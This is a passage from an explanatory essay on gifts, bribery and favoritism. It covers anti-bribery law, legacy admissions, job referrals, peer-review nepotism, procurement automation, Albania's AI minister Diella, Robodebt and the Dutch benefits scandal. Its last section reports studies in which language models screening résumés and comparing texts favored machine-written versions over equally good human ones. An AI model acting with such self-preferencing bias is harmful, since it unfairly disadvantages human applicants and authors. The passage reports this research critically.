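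The ruling doesn't protect an official who agrees on a price first and collects it later. It also leaves states and cities free to ban gratuities. The majority reasonably worried about sending a teacher to prison over a thank-you present, but that worry doesn't apply to $13,000. A mayor who has received that much from one dealer may start to expect it from the next, and the Munich students punished producers who didn't give an expected gift. British law covers rewards for improper conduct as well as inducements, and South Korea's Act applies whether the gift comes before or after the decision.

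### Enforcement in late 2026

In February 2025, President Trump ordered a pause of up to 180 days in most FCPA enforcement. The Justice Department ended the pause in June by issuing guidelines that directed prosecutors to focus on "the vindication of U.S. interests" (quoted in HSF Kramer, 2025) and not on low-value courtesies that are generally accepted in business.

The Justice Department brought only seven FCPA actions in 2025, the fewest since WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* began counting in 2010. Two of them were against companies. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) reports that the department dropped some cases just before trial but won others, and that it indicted a corporation for the first time in 15 years. The journalist Jaclyn Jaeger found that the SEC listed no FCPA cases in 2025, for the first time since 1999. The SEC had brought no new ones by July 2026. Arnold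 & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department was still enforcing the Act that summer while trying to dismiss some prominent older prosecutions.

Congress has not changed the Act itself. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge, so a company that pays a bribe in 2026 could still be charged under a different administration.

The European Union has moved the other way. Its new anti-corruption directive, published in May 2026, sets common definitions of corruption offenses and minimum levels for the maximum penalties in every member state except Denmark, according to eucrim's *Directive on Combatting Corruption Adopted and Published*. The directive covers private companies as well as governments. Member states have until mid-2028 to put most of it into national law.

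One of the offenses is trading in influence, which covers taking payment to use one's influence over an official. In an EU country, it could apply to Rania's uncle if a stranger paid him to make the telephone call, but not if he made it for his niece and asked for nothing in return. The directive therefore does little about unpaid favors between relatives.

### A hamper before the tender

Park buys equipment for the water authority in Busan. Two weeks before a tender, during the autumn festival of Chuseok, a salesman sends him a hamper of Korean beef worth 280,000 won (about $200). The same week he takes Park to dinner, at 45,000 won a head. The salesman works for a British company with shares listed in New York, so all three laws could apply.

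Both gifts are within the Korean price limits. Meals may cost up to 50,000 won, and the limit for farm produce doubles to 300,000 won around the festival. But the limits apply only to gifts that serve ordinary social purposes or help official work run smoothly. The anti-corruption commission does not accept that a gift from a bidder to the official handling the tender can do either. Park and the salesman could each have to pay two to five times the gifts' total value, or 650,000 to 1,625,000 won. If prosecutors could show that the hamper was payment for the contract, they could charge both men with ordinary bribery, which carries a prison sentence.

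Under British law, prosecutors would have to prove that the salesman meant to influence Park as an official and win the contract, but not that he expected Park to break any rule. The salesman couldn't rely on the custom of sending hampers at Chuseok, because Korean written law doesn't permit this hamper. A hamper and a dinner alone might not interest a prosecutor, but an email with the line "this should help him remember us" would.

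Under the FCPA, the same email would be evidence of corrupt intent. The exception for facilitation payments wouldn't help, because awarding a contract is not a routine government act, and neither would the defense that local written law allowed the gift. But under the 2025 guidelines, American prosecutors would probably not take the case unless the hamper was part of a much larger scheme.

If Park instead bought equipment for a private shipyard, the FCPA's bribery provisions and the 2016 Korean Act would no longer apply. The salesman could still break British law if he meant Park to choose unfairly, and Korea's Criminal Act punishes employees who take bribes.

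### Whether anti-bribery law imposes Western norms

IBTimes UK's *JPMorgan paying £264m to settle Chinese hiring of 'princelings' probe* describes hiring well-connected people as common in Chinese finance because of guanxi. In *Extraterritorial Restriction of Bribery* (1999), the American law scholar Steven Salbu argued for restraint because cultures draw the line between gifts and bribes in different places, so a country that punishes its companies for what they do abroad risks imposing its own morality on others.

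The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee replied to this kind of relativism in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They allowed each community a "moral free space" in which to set its own norms, if most members actually accept them and they don't conflict with "hypernorms", principles basic enough to judge any community's rules by. A custom of exchanging expensive presents at New Year could satisfy both conditions.

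They thought bribery usually violates both local norms and hypernorms. Nearly every country forbids its own officials to take bribes, so a foreign company that pays one breaks local norms. Bribery also makes officials answer to whoever pays them, which undermines citizens' right to take part in their own government. This second argument is convincing when a minister sells a contract, but less so when a clerk takes a small tip to stamp a form, or when citizens live in a dictatorship and have little say anyway. A critic can also ask who decides what counts as a hypernorm.

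Surveys support the claim about local norms. In the World Values Survey, majorities in most countries, including many with serious corruption, say that taking a bribe is never justifiable. Anna Persson, Bo Rothstein and Jan Teorell interviewed people in Kenya and Uganda for *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (2013) and found that people condemned corruption but took part because they expected everyone else to. So widespread bribery is poor evidence that people approve of it.

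But these surveys ask about bribes, a word that already implies wrongdoing. Someone who thinks bribery is never justified may still regard Park's hamper as a present. The answers show broad agreement that selling public decisions is wrong, but they don't show where people would draw the line between a gift and a bribe, which was Salbu's main concern.

South Korea's law is a better answer to him. The legislature kept the old customs of giving festival gifts and contributing to weddings and funerals, but set limits stricter than anything in the FCPA. A mayor in Indiana, by contrast, could receive $13,000 from a contractor without breaking the federal bribery law. The American and British Acts also defer to foreign written law, so a country that wants to allow a custom can legalize it.

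The charge of imposing American values is more convincing when it concerns enforcement. If Washington pursues foreign bribery mainly where it harms American interests, people in other countries have good reason to doubt that it is defending a minimum standard for everyone.

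## Favoritism in Western admissions and hiring

An American university can usually favor an applicant because his mother studied there, but an American bank may be breaking the law if it hires a Chinese official's son to win business. People in the United States and Sweden gave strongly universalist answers to the car question. Yet many of America's most selective colleges favor their graduates' children, Western employers often hire people their staff recommend, and two Swedish scientists found that a research council had favored its reviewers' associates.

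None of this contradicts the survey. Someone who wouldn't lie under oath for a friend can still recommend him for a job, because the recommendation may be true. These preferences resemble wasta in that they can deprive another applicant of a place. But Rania's uncle went around the ministry's procedure, while a legacy preference, as Americans call the advantage for graduates' children, is part of a college's own. The admissions officer who applies it has usually never met the parents. In Parsons's terms, she follows a general rule with particularist content, since each college favors its own graduates' children.

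### What Harvard's files showed

Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging discrimination against Asian Americans, and the case made detailed admissions data public. *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) used the released documents to study 166,727 American applicants to the classes of 2014 to 2019. Arcidiacono had been an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions and Kinsler had been a consultant, but the group did not fund the paper.

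Legacy applicants, those with family connections to Harvard, were stronger on average than ordinary applicants, so comparing raw admission rates would exaggerate the preference they received. Arcidiacono and colleagues therefore built a statistical model to estimate how much being a legacy would change an applicant's chance of admission if everything else about the applicant stayed the same. The model had more than 350 variables, including grades, test scores, family background and most of Harvard's ratings. They left out Harvard's rating of personal qualities because being a legacy seemed to raise it.

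In this model, being a legacy multiplies an applicant's odds of admission by 8.5. A white applicant with a 10 percent chance has odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11, and multiplying them by 8.5 gives 0.94, which is a 49 percent chance. From the same 10 percent, having two Harvard parents would raise his chance to 65 percent, while being classed by Harvard as disadvantaged would raise it only to 36 percent. A place on the dean's interest list, which includes applicants whose relatives have donated or might donate, would raise it from 10 to 75 percent.

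The model can't account for strengths that Harvard's files don't record. But among white applicants in the bottom tenth for grades and test scores, Harvard admitted 6.35 percent of those who were legacies, children of staff or on the dean's list, and no ordinary applicants. It admitted 5.46 percent of ordinary applicants across all academic levels. To explain this, unrecorded strengths would have to be remarkably common among academically weak applicants in those three groups.

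### How much legacy preference helps the rich

In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) examined how much such preferences help rich families. They linked tax records and test scores to admissions files from several colleges, and focused on the "Ivy-Plus" group (the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). Applicants from the top 1 percent of families by income were 58 percent more likely to get in than middle-class applicants with the same test scores.

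An average Ivy-Plus class of 1,650 therefore had 168 more students from the top 1 percent than it would have if top-1-percent students had attended at the same rate as middle-class students with the same scores. The table divides these extra students by cause.

| Why students from the top 1 percent are overrepresented | Extra students per class |
|---|---|
| Legacy preference | 52 |
| Higher ratings for activities, leadership and other non-academic qualities | 35 |
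| Recruitment of athletes | 27 |
| They apply more often | 34 |
| They accept offers more often | 20 |

Of the 168 extra students, 114 owe their places to admissions decisions. Legacy preference accounts for 46 percent of those 114 and 31 percent of the full 168. Without it, the richest families would still have a large advantage.

To separate preference from qualifications, Chetty and colleagues estimated how colleges treated applicants without alumni parents, then used that estimate to predict how often legacies would have got in under the same treatment. Legacies would have got in only slightly more often than other applicants, but they actually got in about four times as often.

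Chetty and colleagues then looked at legacies who had also applied to other Ivy-Plus colleges. A strength missing from the files should help an applicant everywhere, but legacies did only slightly better than other applicants at colleges their parents hadn't attended. The pattern was similar when legacies of lower-ranked colleges applied to higher-ranked ones, which had less reason to worry that these applicants would choose their parents' college instead. This makes it less likely that colleges turned legacies away because they expected them to go elsewhere.

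Chetty and colleagues found that legacy applicants, whom colleges favored in admissions, were no more likely than comparable applicants to reach the top 1 percent of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work for a prestigious firm, after adjusting for the benefit of attending a better college.

### Donations and community

Colleges defend legacy preferences mainly by saying that families with a long attachment to a college give it money and hold its community together. Stanford told California's legislature in 2020 that donations help support all its students, including those on financial aid, according to Higher Ed Dive's *‘Utter paralysis’: Legacy admissions ban faces tough road in Congress* (2026). Stanford added that a family connection "means nothing" unless an applicant is highly competitive academically. But when a college has far more excellent applicants than places, a preference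 that applies only among them can still decide who gets in.

The evidence on whether legacy preferences increase donations is mixed. Chad Coffman, Tara O'Neil and Brian Starr (2010) compared giving at about a hundred leading American universities from 1998 to 2008 and, after controlling for alumni wealth, found no significant evidence that the preferences increased it. Jonathan Meer and Harvey Rosen's *Altruism and the Child Cycle of Alumni Donations* (2009) found that alumni of one university gave more as their children approached college age and less after a child was rejected, which suggests that some parents hoped for something in return.

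Emilio Castilla and Ethan Poskanzer's *Through the Front Door* (2022), a study of one elite college, supported part of the colleges' case for legacy preferences. Legacies there were more likely to accept an offer, and their families were better able to make large gifts, but the legacies weren't stronger students. Legacy families may give generously because they are rich and fond of the college, and many might go on giving even if their children had to compete like everyone else. If so, a college could end the preference without losing much money. A college that relies on a few very large donors would have more to lose, and an average across a hundred universities is a poor guide to how much.

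Johns Hopkins ended its legacy preference in 2014. Its president wrote that between 2013 and 2023 the share of new students with a family connection fell from 8.5 to 1.7 percent, while the share who had low incomes or were the first in their family to attend college rose from 16.7 to 30.8 percent, according to the Free Beacon's *Senators Aim to Ban Legacy Preference in College Admissions*. Ending the preference can't explain all of that rise, which was about twice as large as the fall in family connections. A $1.8 billion gift for financial aid in 2018 also made the university cheaper for poorer students.

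### State bans and college policies in late 2026

About half of American four-year colleges considered legacy status in 2015, but only 23 percent did in 2024, according to a report by the advocacy group Class Action (described in Alonso 2026, *Legacy Preferences Have Declined but Persist at Highly Selective Colleges*). Among the 89 colleges that admit a quarter of applicants or fewer, 57 percent still did. The preference is therefore more common where places are scarce, much as Soviet citizens used blat, the exchange of favors through personal connections, to get scarce goods.

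Colorado passed the first state restriction on legacy preferences in 2021, and California, Illinois, Maryland and Virginia followed. Virginia's law covers only public institutions. California's, which took effect in fall 2025, also covers private colleges, but Stanford kept its preference, gave up state financial aid and replaced it with its own money. Losing state aid is a stronger deterrent for colleges that can't afford to replace it.

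Senators from both parties reintroduced the Merit Act in July 2026. It would deny accreditation to colleges that give preferential treatment to relatives of alumni or donors. Higher Ed Dive's *Bipartisan group of senators introduce bill to ban legacy admissions* reports that the bill defines such treatment as making those ties the "determinative factor". A college could reply, as Stanford does, that it never admits anyone for that reason alone. The bill's effect would therefore depend largely on whether "determinative" covers deciding between two excellent applicants. In September, Higher Ed Dive quoted specialists who doubted that Congress would pass a ban soon. A committee of Yale professors had recommended in April that Yale reduce its own preferences.

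### What an employer learns from a referral

The American sociologist Mark Granovetter surveyed 282 professional, technical and managerial workers in Newton, a suburb of Boston, for *Getting a Job* (1974). About 56 percent had found their job through a personal contact. When he asked some of them how often they had been seeing that contact, only 17 percent said often. Most of the contacts were therefore acquaintances, whereas job-seekers in Tianjin relied on close ties.

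Hearing about a vacancy from an acquaintance does little harm to anyone else. But employers also prefer applicants whom their staff recommend. An employee may know things about a friend that an interview wouldn't reveal, such as whether he turns up on time. She may also keep an eye on him at work because his mistakes would embarrass her. Or she may have recommended him just as a favor.

These explanations make different predictions. If an employee passes on useful information, the person they recommend should work well even if the two never meet on the job. If monitoring matters, that person should work harder when their performance could hurt the friend who recommended them. If employees are doing favors, they should recommend different people once a bad choice costs them money.

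Stephen Burks and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, analyzed personnel records from nine large firms in trucking, call centers and high technology. On most measures, referred workers were no more productive than others, but they were less likely to quit. Referred truck drivers also had fewer accidents, and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. Call centers and trucking firms made more profit from referred workers, mainly because these workers stayed longer and cost less to recruit. These firms therefore had a financial reason to hire them, beyond indulging their employees. But personnel records cover only the people a firm hired, so they can't show whether it rejected better applicants who had no referral.

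*Why the Referential Treatment* (Pallais and Sands, 2016) avoided this problem with three experiments in an online labor market. Pallais and Sands hired workers, asked them to refer others, and then hired every applicant, referred or not. Referred workers performed better and stayed longer than the others, even when they had no contact with their referrers, and their visible qualifications didn't fully explain the difference. They did particularly well when they worked directly with their referrers. Pallais and Sands found no evidence that referred workers worked harder to protect the friendship or the referrer's position. The results therefore suggest that referrals help because they carry information about workers and because friends work well together, rather than because referrers monitor the people they refer. However, people who share an office may feel more pressure than people who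 work online.

### When a bad referral costs money

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, tested for favoritism by varying how they paid for referrals. They paid 561 men in Kolkata, India, 135 rupees each (more than a typical day's income) to answer a survey and solve puzzles by arranging colored squares. Each man could then earn a finder's fee by bringing back a male friend or relative who would be good at the task. They offered some men a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees, and the others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on how well their recruit did.

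When a man returned with his recruit, the researchers told him before the recruit started that he would get the full bonus however the recruit performed. He then had no reason to coach or pressure the recruit, so any effect of the bonus had to come from his choice of recruit.

Men who had been offered a bonus were 7 percentage points less likely to bring a relative and 8 points more likely to bring a coworker. The drop in relatives is large, since fewer than 15 percent of the men brought one. Men who were good at the puzzles recruited other good solvers only when their own pay depended on it. Men who were bad at the puzzles couldn't pick good solvers under either contract.

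The experiment shows that an employee can have useful information and still not use it for his employer. He may have good reason to help a cousin, since the men often relied on relatives in hard times. Beaman and Magruder also cite research on a British fruit farm where managers' favoritism toward friends lowered productivity until the researchers linked the managers' pay to output.

The Kolkata jobs involved only a few hours of puzzles. An employee who expects to stay at a firm has a reputation to protect, which could discourage bad referrals much as the bonus did. But a permanent job is also a much bigger favor to a friend, which could make a bad referral more tempting.

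Hiring through referrals can disadvantage outsiders even when the people referred are qualified. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*, Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi and found that men referred few women, although they could refer qualified women when the researchers asked for them. An employer that fills vacancies mainly through referrals from male staff will miss many good female candidates, even if none of those men dislikes women.

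### Working for a parent's employer

Of all referrers, parents probably know a candidate best and have the strongest reason to exaggerate. Miles Corak and Patrizio Piraino found in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Employers* (2011) that about 40 percent of a group of young Canadian men had at some time worked for an employer that had also employed their father. In adulthood, between 6 and 9 percent had the same employer as their father. Sons of the highest-paid fathers were especially likely to work for their father's employer.

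A son may join his father's firm because it is the largest in town, so counting such cases doesn't measure favoritism. The economist Matthew Staiger (2021) came closer to measuring the benefit of a parent's connection by comparing young Americans whose parent's employer happened to be hiring when they entered the labor market with similar people whose parent's employer was not. About 7 percent of young workers found their first stable job with a parent's employer, and he estimated that this raised their initial earnings by about 30 percent, mainly because it got them into firms that paid more.

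The comparison is good evidence that the connection caused the higher earnings, but it doesn't show why these firms hired their employees' children. A mother may have truthfully told her manager that her daughter was reliable, or the manager may have wanted to keep the mother happy. Either way, an equally reliable young woman whose mother cleaned offices for a low-paying firm missed the chance to be hired.

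### Favoritism in Swedish research grants

*Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997), by Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, examined 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from Sweden's Medical Research Council, which released the reviewers' scores only after a court ruling. The study compared applicants' competence scores with their publication records. Applicants with a tie to a committee member, such as a former supervisor, scored higher than equally productive applicants without one. The advantage was equivalent to about three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*, and men had an advantage of about the same size over women.

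Committee members couldn't score applicants they had ties to, so the higher scores came from other members of the committee. This resembles blat through a go-between, although the other members may have sincerely taken having a respected supervisor as a sign of an applicant's quality. Barring a member from one decision evidently isn't enough to prevent favoritism if the others know whom he would have chosen.

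In *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (2008), Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten repeated the analysis with applications from 2004. Women no longer scored lower than comparable men, but applicants with ties to reviewers still scored about 15 percent higher than others. This second finding of an advantage for applicants with ties makes it much less likely that the first was due to chance in a small sample.

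Reviewers' closeness to an applicant's field can also help them judge the work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li studied grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were biased in favor of work related to their own, but they were also better at judging its quality. She estimated that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding everyone with a connection would therefore remove useful knowledge along with the bias.

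### When a preference becomes nepotism

The studies of referrals suggest that favoring a candidate because of a personal tie becomes nepotism when the tie helps him more than is justified by what it reveals about how well he would fill the position. One way to test for this is to imagine that the same information had come from someone who knew the candidate equally well but didn't care whether he succeeded. If the decision would have been different, the tie itself influenced it.

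Legacy preferences fail this test. Being a graduate's child reveals little about an applicant that his file doesn't, other colleges give him hardly any credit for it, and legacies do no better in later life than comparable applicants. If a college counts a family's generosity because part of a student's role is to help support the institution, then a rich stranger should get the same advantage, and a graduate who became a poorly paid teacher should expect none for her daughter. Unlike someone practicing ordinary nepotism, an admissions officer who favors legacies isn't betraying her employer, because the college has approved the preference. But the applicants who lose their places never agreed to it.

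It is harder to judge whether hiring a referred engineer is favoritism. Suppose Tom and a stranger apply to a firm that scores engineers out of 100. Tom scores 70 and the stranger 73. Priya, who worked with Tom for three years, says he finishes projects other people abandon. Her earlier referrals have usually done about 5 points better than their scores predicted, so the firm can reasonably treat Tom as a 75 and hire him. If the stranger had scored 80 and the firm still hired Tom to please Priya, that would be nepotism, even though Tom can do the job. If Priya were Tom's sister, the firm should probably add fewer points, because she would have more reason to exaggerate.

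Priya shouldn't make the decision herself, and a bonus that depends on Tom's performance would give her a reason to be honest about him. The stranger could still object that his former colleagues would have praised him just as warmly, but none works at this firm. If the firm hires Tom as a 75, the stranger isn't a victim of nepotism, but he has a fair complaint if the firm never asked for his references.

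## Replacing officials' discretion with automated procedures

If Priya is kept out of the decision about Tom, somebody else at the firm still has to make it. Governments have often tried to leave as little as possible to anyone's judgment, first with written examinations and later with software. This is hardest in public purchasing, because an official can favor a supplier at several stages and software controls only some of them.

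### Five chances to favor a supplier

Suppose Park, the equipment buyer in Busan, needs forty pumps, and his old friend Choi sells them. Park can help Choi without falsifying anything.

| Step | How Park can help Choi | What software can do | What Park still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Ask for a casing that only Choi's pumps have | Flag requirements that few suppliers meet | What the water authority needs |
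| Announcing the purchase | Publish it just before a holiday, with a short deadline | Put every tender on one website and enforce a minimum period | Whether the need is urgent enough to skip a tender |
| Admitting bidders | Reject a cheaper rival over a missing stamp | Check licenses and tax records automatically | Whether a rival has enough experience |
| Scoring | Tell Choi the other prices, or give him high marks for service | Seal the bids until the deadline and rank them by price | The marks for everything except price |
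| Changing the contract | Agree to a higher price after Choi has won | Record each change and block payments above the budget | Whether the change was necessary |

Software works best when it enforces simple rules. CIN's *Digitalisation for Transparent Public Procurement* describes systems that encrypt bids until the deadline and track later price changes. Kosovo's platform checks that an agency has the money before a tender and reserves it when the tender opens, according to Albeu's *Kosovo prepares to modernize public procurement as signed contracts fall* (2026). This stops officials from promising money their agency doesn't have, but they can still use the money to buy from a friend.

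The specification is much harder to automate. A program can detect that only one firm makes the casing, but Park may say that no other casing fits his pipe. Someone who knows about pumps has to judge whether he is telling the truth.

### Examinations before software

Governments used impersonal procedures to choose officials long before they used them to choose suppliers. Imperial China selected many of its officials by written examination until 1905. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), clerks covered candidates' names and copied their papers so that an examiner couldn't recognize a friend's son by his handwriting. This made guanxi (personal connections) with examiners much less useful, though families who could pay for tutors still had an advantage.

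Britain's Northcote–Trevelyan report recommended competitive examinations in 1854, and the United States adopted them for some federal jobs in 1883, after a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield. Britain's Colonial Office kept appointing governors by patronage until 1930, which allowed the economist Guo Xu to measure the harm patronage did.

In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Xu used personnel and financial records from 1854 to 1966. He identified governors who shared ancestry or schooling with the minister in charge of the colonies. Ministers changed with governments in London, so a governor could gain or lose a connection from one year to the next. Under patronage, connected governors were more likely to get better-paid colonies. They also granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. These gaps disappeared after the reform.

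Following the same men over time makes it hard to attribute the results to well-connected people being worse administrators in general. A governor whose friend controlled his next posting apparently had less reason to work hard. But revenue is an imperfect measure of how well he governed, since colonial subjects might have been glad to pay less tax to an empire they hadn't chosen.

In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso followed public employees in Brazil from 1997 to 2014 and compared supporters of parties that narrowly won local elections with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. Close races are partly a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Supporters of the winners were much more likely to get public jobs, and political hiring brought in less competent people. Brazil requires examinations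 for permanent posts, but politicians can fill some other posts without them.

Examinations can change who gets hired without improving the service. Diana Moreira and Santiago Pérez found in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (2024) that the American reform brought people with better professional backgrounds into the customs service and reduced turnover. The reform didn't make customs collection more cost-effective, possibly because offices hired more people into posts exempt from the examinations.

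### What electronic systems changed

Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues tested online tendering in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016). Regions of India and Indonesia had introduced it for public works at different times, so the researchers could compare places that had it with places that didn't yet. They found no evidence that it lowered prices, but roads in India were better and projects in Indonesia had fewer delays. Winning contractors were also more likely to come from outside the region. Good firms from elsewhere could now get bidding documents without visiting a local office, and this probably mattered more than any change in the officials.

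In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported a randomized test of biometric payments in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. It covered 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Workers on a public employment scheme had received their wages through local officials, who could keep part of the money or claim wages for people who hadn't worked. The new system paid workers after checking their fingerprints.

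Two years later, only about half the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the new system. Households there still earned 24 percent more from the scheme than households elsewhere, although the government spent no more on it. The share of money that went missing fell by about 41 percent, so some of what officials had been taking was evidently reaching workers.

The same researchers got a much worse result when they studied food rations in Jharkhand. Requiring a fingerprint check did not by itself measurably reduce theft, and it cut benefits by about 10 percent for households that hadn't already linked an identity number to their ration card. Andhra Pradesh had let officials pay people without a fingerprint check when necessary, which left room for cheating but also let people with worn fingerprints collect their wages.

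Ukraine put nearly all public purchasing on one platform, ProZorro, which became compulsory for all public bodies in August 2016. Bidders make an opening offer and can then lower it in three rounds of an online auction, without seeing each other's names. Anyone can read the bids afterwards. At first, the law required a competitive procedure only for goods and services worth at least 200,000 hryvnias, so public bodies could still make smaller purchases directly from a supplier they chose.

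People often measure ProZorro's savings as the gap between the buyer's expected price and the winning bid. If an official expects to pay 120 for something worth 100 and the winning bid is 108, the system records a saving of 10 percent on a purchase that cost 8 percent too much. *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine* (Andrii Kovalchuk, Charles Kenny and Mallika Snyder, 2019) compared tenders before and after the reform and found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and faster contracting. This evidence is weaker than that from the Indian experiment because the whole country switched within a short time, which left no good comparison group.

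### Why discretion helped in Pakistan and hurt in Hungary

Taking away discretion can also make purchasing worse. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat reported an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who bought supplies such as paper and printer toner. Some officers got more freedom from the auditors who approved their spending, some could earn bonuses for good performance, some got both, and a control group got neither.

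Officers with more freedom paid 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. Bonuses had little effect on average. Freedom helped most where the auditor had tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, because an honest officer can't bargain well with a supplier who doesn't know when he will be paid.

Ferenc Szucs found the opposite in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2023). Hungary let officials invite firms of their choice to bid for contracts below a certain value, instead of holding an open auction. Officials who used this freedom paid higher prices to less productive firms, and politically connected firms benefited.

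The results are compatible because the reforms changed different things. In Pakistan, the auditors also had discretion, which they used to delay purchases. The experiment moved power from them to the purchasing officers, who bought cheap goods whose prices are easy to compare. The officers also knew that researchers were recording what they paid, which may have discouraged favoritism. In Hungary, the reform removed competition, and outsiders can't easily tell what a one-off building project should have cost.

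The effect also depends on how many officials want to favor someone. Suppose that with more discretion, honest officials would pay 9 percent less and those with friends to help would pay 20 percent more. If a share *q* of officials have friends to help, and all officials spend the same amount, discretion saves money only when 20*q* is less than 9(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is below about 31 percent. But *q* may rise once officials have more discretion, because such posts attract people who want to use it for their friends.

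Overpaying is poor evidence of favoritism. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Bandiera, Prat and Tommaso Valletti estimated that 83 percent of the waste in Italian public bodies' purchases of standard goods brought the officials no benefit. The officials may have lacked the skill to buy well, or followed rules that made it difficult. Stricter rules would do little to reduce most of the waste and might add to it.

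### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, proposed software as a remedy for personal ties. Radio Nacional's *NY Times për Diellën*, a translation of a New York Times report, says that he called Albania a country of cousins, where fully fair dealings are difficult. In September 2025, he gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal. DW quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

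Diella mainly helps citizens apply for government services online, which is useful against petty corruption because people used to bribe clerks for faster paperwork. Its role in tenders is much less clear. According to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026), the head of Albania's procurement agency told reporters nearly a year after Diella's appointment that the project was still in development and that staff had only just drafted its technical specifications. A digital expert quoted in ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) described Diella as a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

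Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the presidential decrees concerning Diella. The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality, not a member of the cabinet. They held that the official or body with the legal power to act remains responsible for anything done with AI. Two judges dissented, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

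The court said it couldn't review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had chosen. Some reports treated the ruling as a victory for Diella, but, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, the court did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. The principle about responsibility matters more in practice, because an official who awards a contract on Diella's advice can't blame the software when a losing bidder objects.

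The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella, is itself under investigation. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They charged the director and her deputy, and authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but by August 2026 nobody had been indicted. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

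The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone had used the platform for wrongdoing. The investigation therefore doesn't show that the software is corrupt, but it does make it reasonable to ask, as the *New York Times* did according to Alfapress, whether the people who control such a system could make it ignore evidence of corruption.

On November 17, 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, he presented it alongside a plan for centralized purchasing in which AI would analyze risks and prepare documents, while Diella would manage a virtual file for each business. Most of these tasks assist officials.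 There is still no record of contracts that Diella has awarded, so the case does not yet show whether software chooses suppliers more fairly than people do.

### Rules without exceptions

Automation can also do great harm even when no one favors a friend. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme took each person's annual income from tax records and often divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, as if the person had earned the same amount in each.

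Suppose a woman claims benefits while out of work for half the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. She would then have to find old payslips to prove it. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

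Robodebt applied one formula to everyone and gave no advantage to officials' friends. In Hooker's terms, the government applied a bad rule impartially. Staff looking at the woman's records could have seen that her income was uneven, but the scheme had largely removed that check.

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Under a harsh rule, some had to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a small mistake such as a missing signature. From 2013, a biased computer model helped to choose which claims officials examined. It counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

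Software caused only part of this. People at the tax authority had decided that a family could lose everything over a small mistake, and for years the courts agreed. But an official with the freedom of Paulo's clerk, who accepted a form with a photocopy missing, could have spared many of these parents. An official who has the discretion to help a friend can also correct a rule that is plainly producing the wrong result.

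Language models that judge applications can introduce a different kind of favoritism. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang had models compare résumés written by people with versions written by models. The models tended to choose their own versions, even when the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés.

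Walter Laurito and colleagues reported a similar preference in *AI–AI Bias* (2025). Models choosing between descriptions of products, research papers and films picked the machine-written one more often than human readers did. Employers now use newer models, which may behave differently. Xu, Li and Jiang also found that simple countermeasures reduced the bias by more than half.

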